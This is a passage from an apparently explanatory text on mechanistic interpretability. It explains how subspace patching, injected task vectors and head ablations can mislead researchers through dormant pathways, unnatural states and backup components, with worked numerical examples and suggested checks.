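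A vector's length also matters when researchers combine vectors. Davidson and colleagues found that adding an instruction vector and a demonstration vector together usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggested that the two carried complementary information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. For those models, the benefit may have come from a stronger intervention rather than from additional information.

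### Ways an intervention can mislead

#### Dormant pathways

Subspace patching copies only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions. It can combine a part of the state that has no effect on the output with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2023, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

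Suppose a state has two entries, (a, b). The first is 1 for first-item prompts and −1 for last-item prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher patches along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2 from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0):

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · u) u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the answer changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the rule, although it uses neither entry for this in ordinary runs.

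The remedy is to patch each part separately and then the whole state. In the example, copying only the first entry has no effect because later layers ignore it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the full state also has no effect. When a single direction has a larger effect than the full state that contains it, a dormant pathway is a likely reason. This check is especially important for directions found by training, because gradient descent will use any pathway that improves the score.

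#### States the model never produces

Even a simple patch can create an unnatural state. In an example from Grant and colleagues, ordinary states fill a circle of radius r. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common techniques produced states measurably different from those in ordinary runs: adding mean differences, rebuilding states with sparse autoencoders, and patching along learned directions.

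An unnatural state is harmless to some claims. If an intervention adds an unnatural part δ to the state h, and the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W with Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh and the result doesn't change. But an unnatural state can cause problems if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. The output can then look right for the wrong reason, or the model's behaviour can change in situations that the researcher didn't test.

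Injected task vectors carry this risk because researchers often enlarge them. Wessel's vector had to be scaled to 25 times its natural length to work well, and Opiełka and colleagues got their best results by multiplying vectors by 10 or 15. A sensible precaution is to compare the state after injection with states from ordinary in-context runs, and to report accuracy at the vector's natural length as well as at the best scale.

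Grant and colleagues propose an additional training loss for methods that learn which directions to patch. The loss keeps patched states close to natural ones. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the difference between patched and natural states without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. They describe it as a first step, since a patched state can be close to natural ones and still activate an unusual pathway.

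#### Backup components

Suppose head A normally adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and a backup head B adds the same 3 points only when A is missing. Removing either head alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 3 points.

One remedy is to remove heads in groups, though this requires some idea of which heads belong together. Another is to remove A while freezing all later components at their outputs from the normal run, so that B can't respond and the 3-point loss appears. Freezing measures only A's direct contribution, so it would miss a head that works by influencing others.

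Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may encode the task before function-vector heads carry it out, or may be a backup that ordinary patching doesn't reveal. Removing the function-vector heads and then testing whether the concept-vector heads become necessary would help decide between these two roles.

#### Inferring necessity from sufficiency

Injecting a vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, but not whether the model needs it. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: associations, the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened on a particular input. In their example, if changing an activation makes a model refuse requests, that is evidence that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other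 prompts.

Researchers should test a task vector both by adding it and by removing it. If injecting the first-item vector into zero-shot prompts makes the model choose the first item, they should also remove that vector's direction from runs with first-item demonstrations. If the model then fails, and removing a random direction of similar size does less harm, the model probably needs the information in that direction for the task. If it still succeeds, either the demonstrations lead to the answer by another route or a backup mechanism has taken over. Repeating the removal with later components frozen can help distinguish the two.
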